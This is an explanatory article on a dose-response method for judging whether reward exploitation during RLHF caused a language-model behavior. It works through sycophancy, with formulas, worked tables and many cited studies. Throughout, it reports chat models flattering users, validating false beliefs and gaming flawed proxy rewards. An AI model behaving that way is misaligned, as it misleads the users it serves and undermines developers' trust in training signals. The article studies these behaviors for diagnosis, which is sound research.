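# The optimization dose-response test for reward exploitation in language models

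## What the test claims and what it needs

The optimization dose-response test is a method for judging whether a flawed reward produced a language model's behavior. Developers train chat models partly by rewarding good answers, but the reward measures answer quality imperfectly. If a behavior comes from flaws in the reward, more optimization against the reward during training should produce more of the behavior, much as a larger dose of a drug produces a stronger side effect. The test relies on the reverse inference. When a behavior grows with the amount of optimization, the investigator concludes that a flawed reward produced it.

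Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users, is a convenient working case. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 chat models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

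A language model's flattery could have three sources. The developer may have chosen it because pleased users come back, the model may have learned it from its training text, or training may have optimized too hard for a reward that overvalued agreement. The remedy is to change the policy, the data, or the reward, respectively, but the flattering replies look the same in all three cases, so an outsider can't tell from them which change is needed.

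### How a chat model acquires its habits

Developers train language models in stages, and a model can pick up a habit in any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on curated pairs of instructions and answers. Next, in preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a separate scoring model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the answer pairs. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang,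 Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence of pretraining, SFT and preference training as a quasi-standard. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining for the company's first open-weight model, followed by over 100 million sampled attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning.

People cannot grade 100 million answers, so for tasks that no program can check, developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the most common version, it gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%.

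The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. It stands in for the gold reward, which is the value that careful people or a stronger evaluator would assign. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) assumes that nobody observes the gold reward and that the proxy is based on a finite set of pairwise comparisons. The reward model may fit those comparisons badly, and the raters may also favor the wrong thing. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than candid ones, but the flattery left them less willing to repair the conflict under discussion. A reward model trained on such ratings will tend to score agreement too highly.

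Optimizing a language model against a proxy reward improves its answers up to a point. Beyond that point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed this by using a large reward model in place of human judges to supply the gold reward, and training smaller proxy models on its labels. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward signal is itself a learned model.

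There are several ways to vary the amount of optimization. The simplest is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a model whose weights stay fixed and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. There is no optimization at n = 1, and optimization increases with n.

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, changes the weights, and the usual measure of optimization is the KL divergence from the reference policy, the model from which optimization starts. It is the average, over many answers from the optimized model, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under that model than under the reference policy. Zero means that each answer is equally likely under both models. If every answer the optimized model gave were twice as likely under it as under the reference policy, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Developers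 often subtract a penalty proportional to this divergence from the reward to keep the model close to the reference policy. The optimization strength, s, is the inverse of the penalty's coefficient, so raising s lets the model move further from the reference policy to gain reward. Best-of-n also has a KL divergence, which a short formula gives from n alone, but Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence to have the same effect.

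### Two predictions and one inference

The dose is the amount of optimization against a reward, counted in best-of-n size, KL divergence, training steps or reward gained. The response is the rate or level of the behavior at a given dose. The test then makes two predictions:

1. The suspect behavior rises with the dose.
2. Comparison traits, which the developers intended or the model copied from examples, stay flat over the same doses.

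If both hold, the investigator infers that the suspect behavior is a product of reward exploitation.

A toy calculation shows where the predictions come from. Suppose one in five of a model's answers flatters the user, and the reward model always scores a flattering answer above a candid one. Best-of-n then returns a candid answer only when all n draws are candid, which happens with probability 0.8^n. The share of flattering answers returned rises from 20% at n = 1 to 59% at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16. If British spelling also appears in one in five answers but is unrelated to the score, its share stays at 20% for every n.

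*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states the claim in general form. If an undesirable attribute is over-represented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers, stronger optimization makes it more common, both in best-of-n and in training with a KL penalty. The paper adds that optimization amplifies this bias but does not create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward.

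Their argument uses a known reward to predict the curve it will produce. The dose-response test instead infers an unknown reward from an observed curve, which is justified only if nothing else would have produced the same curve. But many things rise with optimization, including capabilities, and a rise in capabilities is not exploitation. Reflection, for example, reports that its model's capabilities kept improving as the company added reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau.

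The curve alone also doesn't show that a trait is exploited. An exploited trait is one that the proxy overvalues, so that more of it lowers the gold reward. Counting flattering answers at each dose shows at best that the proxy overvalues flattery, so someone still has to judge whether the answers got worse.

### Four explanations

Flattery is usually explained as reward exploitation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups sycophantic agreement with verbosity and fabricated reasoning as strategies that together widen the gap between proxy and true reward. The ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected make this explanation plausible. They show that data that could produce a flawed reward exist, but not that any particular developer's reward model has the flaw.

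An intended trait is one that the developers chose to reward or wrote into the training examples. In 2023 several chat models refused harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, and critics blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method, because the developers chose the balance between safety and other capabilities in their guidelines for the data. His example also shows a weakness in the second prediction. An intended trait stays flat only when the reward doesn't depend on it. Once developers put it into the reward, it rises with the dose as an exploit would, and only a judgment about gold reward can distinguish the two. Training for an intended trait can also produce an unintended one. The Indian Express' *Your AI buddy is a sycophant, not a friend* describes a study in *Nature* in which making models warmer increased their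 tendency to validate users' false beliefs.

Imitated traits come from pretraining text or fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families, on three benchmarks. By the end of SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the score they would have after preference training, which suggests that the sycophancy was imitated. However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement more than doubles at the DPO stage in OLMo 3 7B, a model from one of those three families. Yang and colleagues found rises of two to four percentage points at that stage.

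The conflict probably comes from the choice of measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues this about the older disagreement over whether pretrained models are sycophantic at all. How often a model changes its answer under pressure depends on both how far the user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer, and post-training changes the second far more than the first. The same model can therefore produce a steep curve or a nearly flat one, depending on what the investigator measures.

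The fourth explanation is the most problematic for the test. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not target it but it changes anyway because it is correlated with what the reward favors. The paper compares this to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's work breeding silver foxes. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations he also had foxes with floppy ears and curled tails.

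In one experiment, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's hint in each prompt and a reward for correct answers only. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation by the end of training. When they were right 25% of the time or less, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. Each question had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. The model therefore learned to defer in the runs where deferring led to more correct answers. The reward contained no error and did not favor agreement itself, but an investigator who saw only that deference was rising would have concluded that the reward was flawed.

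Something similar may happen in preference training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) investigates why sycophancy rises during OLMo 3's DPO stage. A language model judge and probes of the model's internal activations each found at most a minimal sycophantic signal in the training pairs. Removing 30,000 of the pairs that one probe flagged reduced sycophancy only slightly. Either the signal is too diffuse for these tools to detect, or sycophancy increased as a side effect of something else that the pairs favored, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which.

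### The parent idea in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used dose-response relationships as evidence of causation for decades, and they have a clear understanding of how this inference can fail. In *The Environment and Disease*, Hill (1965) proposed nine viewpoints, which he did not intend as a checklist, for judging whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. One was the "biological gradient", which he illustrated with the linear rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked per day. He thought this added a great deal to the evidence that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

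*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a gradient may deserve less weight than people commonly give it. A confounder, a third factor that drives both exposure and disease, can produce a gradient. In the paper's simplified example, active tuberculosis increases step by step with alcohol consumption because overcrowded housing increases both. A real cause may also show no gradient, because some exposures, such as allergens, act only above a threshold.

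They recommend negative controls as a safeguard, which are outcomes that the exposure cannot affect but the confounder can. For example, drinking does not cause head lice, so if the drinkers in a study have more lice, overcrowding is probably still distorting the data, and the result for tuberculosis is suspect too.

Confounding takes a different form in language models. Hill could not assign people to smoke, but an experimenter can set n to 4 or 16 on the same model and prompts, so no outside factor decides which answers get the higher dose. Features of the answers are still correlated, though. If flattering answers also run longer and the reward model overvalues length, flattery will rise with n even if the score doesn't depend on flattery itself. A suitable negative control removes the suspected link and keeps everything else the same. Soubki and colleagues included one by training the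 same model on the same problems without hints, and its rate of following wrong hints remained near zero at the end. A developer's full training run is closer to Hill's situation, because the data, answer length and number of steps may all change together.

The curve can also stay flat for most of the run if the model first finds an exploit late in training.

### What each kind of access allows

The strongest evidence requires control of the training run, which outsiders almost never have. A developer can repeat the run with a heavier KL penalty or a corrected reward while holding everything else fixed, and can inspect the reward model's scores for flattering and candid answers.

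An investigator who cannot intervene in training can still draw the curve from saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses four from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 to test whether the model becomes more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader as training proceeds. Outsiders can get such checkpoints of a commercial model only if the company shares them. A few open projects publish their checkpoints along with the data and recipes. Yang and colleagues studied three model families released this way, and they note that they could not have done the work with the final weights alone. However, their comparison uses only one checkpoint per stage. Moving from SFT to DPO to RLVR changes the data and the method as well as the dose, so these points form a weaker series than several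 checkpoints from within one stage.

An investigator who has only the final weights can't recover the original curve, but can optimize the model further. Best-of-n sampling or further training against a reward model the investigator chooses gives a proper series of doses. The results show the effect of that reward model, which may differ from the developer's in just the respect that matters.

Testing a model through its chat interface measures a behavior at only one dose of optimization, and the size of that dose is unknown. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it replied, "I agree with part of that". When the journalist made the opposite claim in a fresh conversation, it replied, "Broadly, yes". This is a small but usable measurement of a tilt toward the user, but it doesn't show where the tilt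 came from. An investigator could repeat the test on each new release, but would not know how much optimization separated one release from the next or what else the developer had changed.

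## What a rising curve proves mathematically

Shapira and colleagues base their claim about amplification on an idealized model of training, which gives a formula for how optimization changes any behavior that an investigator can score. The formula contains the proxy reward and the reference policy, but not gold reward. A rising curve is therefore evidence that the proxy reward favors the behavior, but it does not show whether the behavior should be rewarded.

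### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, and let r(y) be the proxy reward for that answer. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward under π − (1/s) × KL divergence of π from π₀

where s is the optimization strength. The policy that does this best is

π_s(y) = π₀(y) × e^(s·r(y)) / Z(s)

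The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(s·r(y)). It then divides by Z(s), the average of e^(s·r) over the reference policy's answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short. Solving the formula for r(y) and putting the result back into the objective turns the objective into

(1/s) × ln Z(s) − (1/s) × KL divergence of π from π_s

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π_s is the unique best choice. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a compact version of this argument and traces its history. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Shapira and colleagues write β for s, while Dymetman writes β for 1/s.

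Suppose answer A earns one more unit of reward than answer B. At s = 1, the optimum multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 2.7, and at s = 2 by about 7.4. Two answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. Soubki and colleagues similarly note that a trait can neither rise nor fall if no answer displays it.

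### The change in a trait is a covariance

Now let g(y) score the trait, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Under the optimized policy, the average of g is the reference policy's average of g × e^(s·r), divided by Z(s). Subtracting the starting average of g gives Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

change in the trait = Cov₀(g, e^(s·r)) / Z(s)

Cov₀ is the covariance over the reference policy's answers, meaning the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to have larger values of e^(s·r). The result is exact at any optimization strength.

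At small s, e^(s·r) is close to 1 + s·r, and the change in the trait is close to s × Cov₀(g, r). The first small dose therefore moves the trait in the direction of its covariance with the reward. At any later dose, the slope of the curve equals the covariance of g and r among the policy's answers at that dose. Soubki and colleagues derive a related covariance for single training steps and identify it as the Price equation from evolutionary biology.

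For a yes/no trait that appears in a share p of the reference policy's answers, the covariance with the reward simplifies to

Cov₀(g, r) = p(1 − p) × (mean reward with the trait − mean reward without it)

Under weak optimization, the trait grows exactly when answers that have it receive a higher average reward than answers that lack it. The difference between the two averages is the mean reward gap.

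The factor p(1 − p) matters for the choice of comparison traits. It is 0.25 when half the answers have the trait, 0.16 when 20% do, and about 0.01 when 1% do. With the same reward gap, a trait that starts at 20% initially gains percentage points about 16 times as fast as one that starts at 1%. A comparison trait may therefore stay flat simply because almost all answers have it, or almost none do. Shapira and colleagues point out that the same factor limits sycophancy. If a model gives the same answer with near certainty whatever the user believes, optimization has very little sycophantic agreement to amplify.

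An investigator can partly avoid the problem by picking comparison traits with a similar starting share. Another way is to plot the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the share. On a single prompt, the slope of that curve equals the mean reward gap at the current dose, whatever the starting share.

At higher doses, mean reward no longer determines the direction of the curve. Let m₁ be the average of e^(s·r) among reference answers with the trait, and m₀ the same average among answers without it. Optimization multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀. The exponential weights high rewards heavily, so a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the curve's direction at high s.

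### A trait that starts in one answer in five

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and flattery always adds one unit of reward. The starting odds of flattery are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and optimization multiplies them by e^s. The straight-line estimate in the table comes from the small-s rule, which adds 16 percentage points for each unit of s.

| s | Odds of flattery | Share of answers that flatter | Straight-line estimate |
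|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 40% | 36% |
| 2 | 1.85 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 13.65 | 93% | 84% |

The true curve is S-shaped and steepest near s = 1.4, where half the answers flatter. By s = 4 its slope has dropped to a quarter of that maximum, even though the reward gap is the same throughout. So if a behavior levels off at a high rate late in training, the reward may still favor it as much as before.

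The scale of s also depends on the reward model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling s, so s = 2 under one reward model may be a much larger dose than s = 2 under another.

### The best-of-n version

In best-of-n, an answer wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. The chance that all the other draws score lower is U(y)^(n−1), and any of the n draws may be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of answer y by n × U(y)^(n−1). At n = 4, an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely as before, while an answer at the very top becomes four times as likely. Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues follows in the same way as Theorem 1:

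change in the trait = n × Cov₀(g, U^(n−1))

This formula describes the sampling procedure exactly, apart from ties in the scores. The procedure involves no training, so the result doesn't depend on whether training has converged.

If a fifth of the answers are flattering and always outrank the rest, the formula gives the same shares as the earlier toy calculation, 59% at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so these figures don't depend on whether flattery adds one unit of reward or ten.

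The best-of-n figures depend on what else the reward responds to. Suppose flattery adds one unit to the reward, while qualities unrelated to flattery vary it with a standard deviation of one unit. Many candid answers then outrank flattering ones, and the share of selected answers that flatter reaches only about 38% at n = 4 and 56% at n = 16. The figures for the KL-penalized optimum stay the same, because the extra variation multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor. A shallow best-of-n curve may therefore mean that the reward hardly favors the trait, or that it also responds to many other qualities.

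### Favored traits and exploited traits

Now suppose the trait is a warning users need instead of flattery. A model warns of a dangerous interaction in 20% of its answers about medicines, and raters rightly like the warning, so it adds one unit of reward. The share of answers with a warning rises to 40%, 65% and 93% at the same doses. This curve is identical to the one for flattery at every point, so an investigator could not tell which trait was the mistake by measuring the curves more closely.

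In the idealized model, a rising curve proves that the reward favors the trait, meaning that answers with the trait tend to score higher. To show that the trait also exploits the reward, an investigator needs to measure gold reward and find that it falls as the trait grows.

Formal definitions of reward hacking include this second requirement. In *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The paper's language model experiment used a larger reward model as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while optimizing with the best-tuned KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81, so only the run without a penalty counted as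 reward hacking.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a less demanding criterion. They count any decline in true reward past its peak as hacking, provided the proxy reward and the KL divergence are still rising, even if the model remains better than the reference policy. Investigators who claim exploitation should say which baseline they are using.

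Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all possible policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every useful proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, including those that produce good traits, so showing that a proxy could be exploited is not enough.

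The covariance formula also holds with gold reward in place of g. As s grows, average gold reward rises as long as gold reward and the proxy covary positively across the current policy's answers, and it peaks where that covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues use this zero-covariance condition to find the stopping point for a softened form of best-of-n.

Average gold reward can rise even while a trait is being exploited. Suppose correct reasoning and flattery each appear in 20% of answers, independently, and each earns one unit of proxy reward. Correct reasoning raises gold reward by two units and flattery lowers it by one. At s = 2, both traits appear in 65% of answers, and average gold reward has risen from 0.20 to 0.65. Flattery is still exploited, because gold reward would have reached 1.10 if flattery had stayed at 20%. A harmless trait can just as easily look exploited if another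 trait that grew over the same doses lowered gold reward. The relevant comparison is between answers that differ only in the trait being tested.

### Where the reward gap comes from

For reward models trained on human comparisons, Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters. Their analysis uses the σ(r_A − r_B) rule, known as the Bradley-Terry model. With unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it, the learned difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other.

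In a mixed pair, one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The mean reward gap is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is about one unit, as in the worked example. A mild but consistent preference is enough to produce a steep curve. If raters choose the agreeing answer only 60% of the time in every pair, the gap is about 0.4 units, and the share of flattery still rises from 20% to 56% at s = 4.

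A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so a very small dose of optimization reduces agreement. By s = 1, however, the share of agreeing answers has risen from its initial 20% to 25%, because the very bad answers contribute almost nothing to the exponential average.

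Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry rule. Raters might prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C by the margin the rule requires. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is still positive if the raters' bias exceeds a bound that depends on how badly the model fits. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, a constant preference of about 56% for agreement is enough. If the bias is below the bound, the gap can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers where the raters' average log-odds favor agreement by 0.316 but the fitted reward is 0.066 lower for agreement.

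Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing answer may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers. A developer could test this by having independent raters grade the same answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a bias that comes from the rater's own state and is unrelated to the user's beliefs, so the mechanism isn't specific to sycophancy.

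Shapira and colleagues also take their analysis as support for replacing human raters with written rules or AI feedback, but a reward gap can evidently arise without any human rater. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, which judged answers by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

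### Whether the gap predicts the curve

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's opinion to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer but says they are "really not sure". In others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks, "Are you sure?" The questions included 1,000 from TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions.

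For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, 64 with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers supporting the user's view scored higher on average than those meant to be accurate. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the language model's first answer.

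These figures also mean that the reward favored correction on most prompts, so a curve pooled over all prompts could go either way. Suppose 35% of prompts have a gap of one unit in favor of flattery, the other 65% have an equal gap against it, and flattery starts at 20% on all of them. The pooled share is just under 20% at s = 1, 25% at s = 2 and 33% at s = 4. It has barely moved at s = 1, although flattery has doubled on the first group and fallen by more than half on the second. It then rises because a share that starts at 20% has much more room to grow than to shrink. An investigator who plots only the pooled curve could miss a strong effect at low doses, and at high doses could wrongly conclude that the reward favors flattery in general.

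For this reason, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap before raising the dose. They then ran best-of-n with a different model, a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and used the same reward model to select responses. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on those where it favored correction.

The split is a better test than a single rising curve because the theory had to predict a fall as well as a rise, but it is still limited. The reward model that defined the two groups also chose the winning answers, so some match between the groups and the results was almost guaranteed. The experiment does show that a gap measured on answers written deliberately to agree or correct carries over to the answers another model gives without being told to do either. It can't show that the reward model favored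 agreement itself. The two instructions may have produced different styles, and a preference for encouraging prose would produce the same split. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or for how positive the answers sounded.

They also compared the fine-tuned model with a version trained further with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The PPO version was more sycophantic. This comparison has only two doses, and the reward may have been different. Judging by its name, the PPO model seems to have been trained with the method from *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), which trains its own reward model to score an answer segment by segment.

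A stronger test would remove the gap and check whether the curve flattens. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that should achieve this. Whenever m₁ exceeds m₀, the developer subtracts (1/s) × ln(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the worked example, the correction is exactly one unit at every dose, and flattery stays at 20%. They did not train a model this way. *From Constitutions to Control* tried a similar penalty on the reward model itself. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy substantially narrowed the difference between the model's scores for the same content when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. If a trait stops growing after such a correction, the reward gap was probably the cause, but a correction aimed at drug warnings would flatten their curve too.

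### Where real training departs from the ideal

The exponential formula assumes an unrestricted policy, which can choose the best distribution of answers for each prompt separately. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on some prompts affects its behavior on others. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, an unrestricted policy would have learned to ignore wrong hints, because following them earned no reward. The trained model still followed them when its training hints were right often enough, because a habit that earned reward on some prompts spread to the others. A trait can therefore rise even on prompts where it lowers the reward. Such a rise shows at most that the reward favored the trait somewhere in training.

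Learning algorithms may also take a different path from the ideal one. In the exponential formula, two equally rewarded answers always keep their original ratio. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines a policy with three possible answers, two of which earn the same top reward. Ordinary policy gradient updates adjust each answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so whichever of the two starts out more common pulls steadily ahead. If the two start level and the model learns from small samples, which one takes over depends on chance.

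This is a serious problem for the dose-response test if it also happens in large models, though Geodesic does not claim that it does. A harmless turn of phrase that appears in 60% of the best answers could approach 100% even with no reward gap. Repeating the run with different random seeds would reveal whether a rise came from chance, since the direction would vary, but it would not expose a rise that occurred because one answer was more common at the start, since that answer would rise every time.

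Even an algorithm with a KL penalty may not optimize toward the exponential form. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each answer against others the model gave to the same prompt. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the policies it settles on combine the reward and the reference policy differently. As the policy concentrates on a single answer, the penalty carries less weight relative to the reward, so the same penalty coefficient can represent different doses on different prompts.

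The formula also assumes that training has converged. Shapira and colleagues say PPO approximates the exponential optimum when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network, but developers may stop well before that. The number of training steps is then a separate dose from s, and the formula gives no curve for it. Nobody can sample directly from the exact optimum of a large model either, because, as Khalaf and colleagues explain, choosing even one token correctly would require a sum over every possible continuation of the text.

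Investigators can approximate the exact optimum without training anything by drawing many answers from the reference policy and reweighting them by e^(s·r). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* did this with 8,192 answers per prompt and found that gold reward depended on the number of human comparisons in the same way as under best-of-n. The same pool of answers would give a trait's curve over all values of s for which the pool contains enough high-scoring answers.

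## How the dose is measured, and the curves of proxy and true reward

In the idealized model the dose is s, but real runs may have no KL penalty or may stop early, so experimenters usually measure the dose on another scale, such as n or KL. To use any of these scales, an investigator needs to know how gold reward normally changes along it. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this carefully.

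### A reward model in place of people

The team used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of paying for human ratings at every dose. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

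The rise and later fall in gold reward is clear only in the average over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer among 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, while the top answer among 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

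### Two formulas for gold reward

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. Doubling a small change in a policy roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so d is closer to an ordinary distance. Gold reward starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores.

Best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold reward gained per unit of d at the start, and β is the rate at which that return shrinks as d grows. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). In the reinforcement learning formula, the return shrinks with the logarithm of d, and gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The two β values multiply different quantities, so they can't be compared. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably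 fails there. This is a problem for the dose-response test, because the covariance result is simplest at small doses.

Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. In the first version, the proxy equals gold reward plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, and if noise and gold reward vary equally, only half of the proxy's gain is a gain in gold reward. Gold reward still never falls, at least for normally distributed or tightly bounded noise, but the noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own curve. In the second version, the proxy relies on a pattern that fails for unusual answers. For example, longer answers might be better throughout its training data, but not at ten times the usual length. They attribute most of β, and therefore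 the eventual fall in gold reward, to the second version.

Larger proxies had smaller β values and led to higher peaks in gold reward. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the formula still predicted gold reward well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

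### Converting n into nats

The KL divergence of best-of-n is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of n × U^(n−1), the factor by which selection changes an answer's probability. U is again the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. The average of ln U for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last column below shows the best-of-n formula with made-up coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

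| n | KL (nats) | d | Illustrative gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Equal steps in n add very unequal doses. Going from 1 sample to 16 adds 1.84 nats, while going from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about 4. In this example gold reward peaks near n = 1,400, so an investigator who stopped at 1,000 would see no decline.

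The formula is exact only if the draws never repeat. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is otherwise an upper bound. The paper's example is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better answer's probability, by always returning it, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n gets. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16. For long free-form answers the error is tiny. If no single answer has a probability above one in a million, it is at most 0.0005 nats at n = 16. But tests of sycophancy often ask for a yes or no, or a choice among four options. There the dose can stop growing while n continues to rise, and a flat stretch in the curve may mean only that there were no other answers to select.

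### Why the scales don't convert

A nat of divergence also produces less optimization in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous step ended. Without a penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

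More recent work confirms the difference. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the largest reward gain possible for a given divergence and compared real methods with it on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Supervised fine-tuning may need even more divergence for the same gain. In the experiments in *RL's Razor* (2025), reinforcement learning matched the performance of fine-tuning on fixed examples on a new task, with much less divergence.

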